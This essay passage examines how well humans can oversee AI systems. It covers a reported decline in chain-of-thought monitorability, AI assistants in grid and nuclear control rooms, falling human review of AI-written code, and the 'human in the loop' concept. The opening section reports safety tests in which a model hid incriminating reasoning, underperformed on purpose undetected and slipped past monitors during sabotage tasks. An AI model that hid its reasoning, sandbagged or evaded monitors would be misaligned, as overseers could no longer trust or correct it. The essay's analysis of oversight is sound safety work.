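Monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quotes the more detailed safety document as calling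 the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the steady level in the leaking tank. To the extent that the flags depend on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less in it will draw fewer flags.

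According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which send information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without a written trace. Some outside experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's own results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

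Even a readable chain of thought is the system's own account of itself. It is more like the valve light at Three Mile Island than a gauge on the pipe, so operators need to check it against records that the model did not produce.

### Assistants in control rooms

Most operators will never see a chain of thought. They will see a summary, and the model decides what goes into it.

In California, engineers used to search maintenance requests for terms that signalled trouble, such as a downed line. Latitude Media reports that in the pilot this job went to one of several software agents, which were tested separately before being combined. Khuhro, an executive at the company that sells the tool, says it is now in regular use and analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. Reviewing a day's requests had taken about 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes for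 each of some 700 new requests.

These vendor-reported figures measure speed, not how many problems the tool misses. Khuhro says that when someone raised this at an industry panel, the panellists recommended comparing the tool with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. But people can catch what the tool misses only if they keep reading the requests it has passed.

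Suppose that one night the tool flags 50 of 500 requests and misses one serious problem among the other 450. Reviewers would save little time if they read all 450 as carefully as before, but nobody would find the problem if they skipped them. They could instead read 45 of the 450 each night, chosen at random. That gives only a 10 per cent chance of catching a given night's miss, but if the tool misses one every night, reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one within 22 nights and learning that the tool overlooks some serious problems.

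Researchers have proposed ways to make such assistants more reliable. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a design for grid control rooms in which the figures operators see come directly from the underlying software, and separate code enforces the rules. The model therefore cannot misquote a number, but it could still request the wrong one, such as tomorrow's figure when the operator needs today's. *eGridGPT* describes an assistant that tests its suggestions on a physics-based simulation of the grid. This should expose many bad suggestions, but only in conditions that the simulation reproduces.

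*NuHF-Claw* (2026) goes further and filters according to the operator's condition. It estimates the workload and awareness of someone following procedures in a nuclear control room, predicts the chance of a mistake and adjusts its guidance. Simulator tests indicated that it could anticipate lapses caused by the interface. An operator using it would depend on the software's models of both the plant and the operator.

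How people respond to such assistants over months is still uncertain. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear power that even very accurate systems lead experts to check less, consider fewer explanations and miss more errors when the automation fails. The simulator studies of licensed reactor crews had less clear results, but those crews worked with automation that followed fixed procedures, and a fluent summary that is usually right may be harder to doubt.

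### Code that people no longer read

The best evidence on what happens over time comes from programming, where people already supervise learned systems on a large scale. In June 2025, a company studied by He and colleagues told its engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

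The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI tools had written about 90 per cent of pull requests. Their total number had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the change:

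| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but changes that no person had reviewed increased about ninefold. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

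Developers had to reverse no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but they point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. An automated reviewer may miss the same faults as the tool that wrote the code.

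This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact effect on output is uncertain. The change in review, however, was counted directly. The company measured success by pull requests per engineer, which reflected the faster output but not the fact that people were reading less of it.

### Being informed and having control

Companies often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the phrase confuses two kinds of loop. Someone whose colleagues keep him in the loop receives information and usually doesn't have to act on it. In a control loop like Sheridan's, he can also send commands back, so a person who only receives information isn't in that kind of loop.

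Accidents show that an operator can have information without control, or the reverse. The captain of Qantas 72 had good information but briefly could not control the aircraft. The captain of China Airlines 006 had control but knew too little about what the autopilot was doing. Anthropic had transcripts of its test runs from April onwards, but when it read them in July it could only learn about the incidents, not control them. A programmer who approves a change without reading it can stop the change but has no grounds for doing so.

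Wilson and colleagues also argue that the return path is missing altogether from AI decision systems, such as those that help officials assess people's cases, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to the sources of the data. This seems right for many office decisions but too strong for a grid or a power plant, where the operator's command changes the process and the sensors report the result. The important question there is how much of the return path runs through the model.

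The confusion can have legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under the European Union's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organization that adds a person with no real influence over the decision may therefore deprive people of those rights while appearing to protect them.

Giving people real influence over an AI's decisions doesn't guarantee a better result. A review of more than 100 studies found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. Users rejecting too many right answers, a problem Woods describes, would explain the losses. As models improve, a person who checks every answer may do more harm than good in ordinary cases while remaining the only safeguard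 in unusual ones.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. For an AI agent, the answers depend as much on timing as on authority. A monitor provides control if it blocks an action before it happens, but only information if it reports the action the next morning.

### Telling a wider envelope from a hidden edge

Saariluoma, Myllylä and Cañas (2026), in *Metascience of Content-Based Cognitive Ergonomics*, state as a general principle that no system can adapt to every imaginable environment. If so, a learned system's envelope still has limits, and a test of whether learning has widened it should count how often the system fails without warning, as well as how often it succeeds.

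In a hypothetical test, engineers give three systems the same 200 unfamiliar cases:

| | Conventional | Learned, version A | Learned, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the case correctly | 80 | 150 | 140 |
| Stops or asks for help | 110 | 20 | 55 |
| Fails without warning | 10 | 30 | 5 |

Version A has the highest score, but it fails silently three times as often as the conventional system. If a request for help carries a penalty of 1 and a silent failure a penalty of *c*, the total penalty is 110 + 10*c* for the conventional system and 20 + 30*c* for version A. The conventional system is better whenever *c* is above 4.5, which it would be in most control rooms. Version B does better than the conventional system on every measure, so it has a wider envelope in the sense that matters to an operator. But with only 200 cases, the difference between 5 and 10 silent failures could easily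 be chance.

The test cases have to be unfamiliar to the system, which is hard to ensure when its training data includes much of the internet. Published accidents are unsuitable because the training data may include the reports. Events that happen after training ends are safer.

Engineers should also test the instructions. They could give a system a description of its surroundings that contains one false statement, and measure how often it notices and what it does before noticing. They could also give it a wholly true description and measure how often it doubts something correct, since an assistant that questions everything is as useless as an alarm that never stops. Finally, they could change the conditions an hour after giving an instruction to see whether the system stops following it when it should.

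Another experiment should test what information reaches the operator. Engineers could plant known faults in an agent's work, then give some operators a summary of the work, others the full record, and a third group the original task with no assistant. If operators with the summary miss faults that the others find, the summary is obscuring the limits of what the agent can handle. Giving operators a way to stop the agent, and recording whether they use it in time, would also test whether they can control it.

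These results would apply only to one version of one model. Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so a company that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat the tests each time, and its operators would have to learn where each new version fails.
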